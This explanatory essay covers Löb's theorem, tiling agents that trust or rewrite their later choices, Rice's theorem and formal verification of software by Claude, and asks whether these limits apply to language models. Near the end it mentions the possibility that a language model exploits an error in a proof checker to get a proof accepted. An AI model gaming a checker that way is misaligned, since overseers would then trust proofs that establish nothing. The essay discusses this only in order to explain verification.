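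*Formalizing the presumption of independence* looks for a similar kind of trust in heuristic arguments, which give an estimate that later arguments can change. If someone showed such an estimator that an argument for some conclusion exists, without presenting the argument, the estimator could reasonably change its estimate straight away, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this. The same might work for consistency. ZFC proves that, for any finite set of its own axioms, ZFC can prove that set consistent. The estimator could treat this as a reason to expect ZFC to be consistent, and revise its estimate if a contradiction turned up. The paper presents this as plausible but does not prove it.

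### Trusting one's later decisions

An agent can have good beliefs and still have reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone offers an agent a red button and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it decides each round separately and expects to press red in the other one, its best choice is red, so it ends up with $5. It would do better to rewrite itself to always press green.

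Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not modify the other given the chance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent has no reason to modify its own later choices. The agent needs to know only the rule by which it will make those choices, not what they will be.

The assumptions are strong. There must be no coordination problems like the one with the buttons, and each modification can change only one response to one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it had already worked out what to choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to "knowing how good your next move in chess will be" before finding the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows for error in this estimate. If the error is at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than leaving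 the code alone. The agent's errors would then have to shrink as it learns, which the argument doesn't guarantee. Demski and colleagues say such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice.

### Foreseeing what a program will do

While the Löbian obstacle concerns a system's trust in its own proofs, Rice's theorem limits anyone who studies programs, including their own. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever print "yes". For any program p, we could write a second program that runs p without showing its output, then prints "yes" if p stops. Running the checker on the second program would show whether p ever stops. No program can always determine this, so the checker can't exist. A similar argument works for nearly every other question about what programs compute.

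A checker can still be completely reliable if it sometimes answers "don't know". Programmers can also write their programs so that a checker can handle them.

A program can also be written to defeat a given predictor of its behavior. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the program can obtain its own code and run the predictor on it. It then prints 1 if the predictor answers that it will print 0, and prints 0 if the predictor gives any other answer. So the predictor is either wrong about this program or never answers. This argument doesn't depend on consistency or axioms, and a different predictor, which the program doesn't run, can still be right every time. A logical inductor handles a similar puzzle by staying uncertain. If a sentence is true exactly when the inductor's current probability for it is below 50%, the inductor learns to give such sentences a probability of about 50%.

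An agent that acts on proofs about itself can fail in stranger ways. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) examines what such an agent should do when it finds a proof that it will take a certain action. It could take that action or deliberately do something else, and both policies can cause problems.

Consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in T of this sentence, S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

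1. Suppose that T proves S. Then the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
2. It therefore doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. So S is true.
3. T can follow this reasoning from the agent's code. It proves "if T proves S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

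T has proved nothing false, but the agent has lost $5. Its designer might try to prevent this by programming the agent to take an action whenever it finds a proof that it won't. A consistent T then never proves that the agent won't take the $10.

But suppose a troll under a bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses because its logic T is inconsistent. If T proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the agent won't cross unless it also finds a proof that it won't cross, and crosses anyway to defy that proof. That can happen only if T is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if T proves that crossing leads to an explosion, it does. T can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem T proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent never crosses, although the bridge would have been safe.

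The size of real programs is a more ordinary problem. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights. A computer can read them quickly, but that doesn't tell anyone what they do together. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out, because GPT-3 has only finitely many possible inputs. It reads at most 2,048 pieces of text at a time, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In principle someone could run it on every input and record the results, but the number of inputs has more than 9,000 digits, so this is impossible in practice.

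### Whether the theorems apply to language models

Gödel's theorems are about a definite set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. Alexander gets such a set by imagining a machine that lists what it knows "without outside disturbance". A language model, however, produces text only in response to other text, and often partly at random. Its output may include a sentence in one conversation and the negation of that sentence in the next.

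The incompleteness theorems don't explain why a present-day language model can't guarantee that what it asserts is true. The second theorem limits only consistent formal systems, and the set of everything a model would assert in response to any prompt almost certainly contains some sentence and its negation. If the prompt, the random choices and the length of the answer are fixed, the output is a finite text. Like the list of theorems a mathematician proves in her lifetime, that text isn't a formal system. A model can easily write "everything I assert is true", but the sentence is weak evidence because the model makes mistakes.

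It is also unclear where such a system's own code ends. The weights file doesn't fully describe the working system. Instructions and saved notes can change the system's behaviour without changing the weights, and a model that can run programs and search the internet may reach answers that its weights alone would never produce.

The theorems do apply when a formal checker decides which of a model's proofs to accept. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense when writing such proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid one and the model has to try again.

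If the checker works correctly, Claude and Lean together can prove only theorems of Lean's logic. If that logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This limit comes from the checker's published rules, so it would be the same for a model with different weights, however capable. Claude can still argue in plain English that Lean's logic is consistent, as people do, and readers can judge the argument.

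For similar reasons, the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent today's models from helping to build their successors. They can work on a successor without first proving that it is safe. Developers test a new model before deciding whether to use it, and those tests provide fallible evidence. The obstacle would matter if developers wanted mathematical certainty that a model would stay safe through every later round of self-modification.

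### Proving one property of one program

Mathematical certainty about software is possible when the question is narrow enough. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

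The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Such testing can't show that no crash is possible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for 239 of the small test programs that call these libraries, every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could have tried them all.

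Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Claude needed 239 proofs, not one method that works for every program, and it could change the code when a program turned out to be faulty. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because "this program never crashes" isn't a claim about what anyone can prove. An AI system could prove the same kind of statement about its own code or a successor's.

Anthropic's developers have come close to having an AI system prove things about its own code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate the Claude Agent SDK into Lean. The SDK is a toolkit for building agents that run on Claude, so the model was examining software that surrounds models like itself. Cherny got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but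 warn that finding bugs doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. A proof shows only that a mathematical model of the software meets its specification, which states exactly what the software should do. If the mathematical model or the specification is wrong, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

For the same reason, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that nobody should call a program "formally verified" without naming the property that was proved. Claude's proofs are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler. They do depend on the proof checker and on a mathematical description of the processor and Linux. Keles notes that people now consider whether a language model might have exploited an error in the checker when it wrote a proof.

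A neural network's weights are harder to verify than the software around them, partly because of the network's size and partly because the desired behavior has no exact definition. A memory error does have one, which a proof can use. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula. A language model's answers are more like the seat. Nobody has exactly defined a truthful or harmless answer, so nobody can yet state a theorem that the weights produce such answers.
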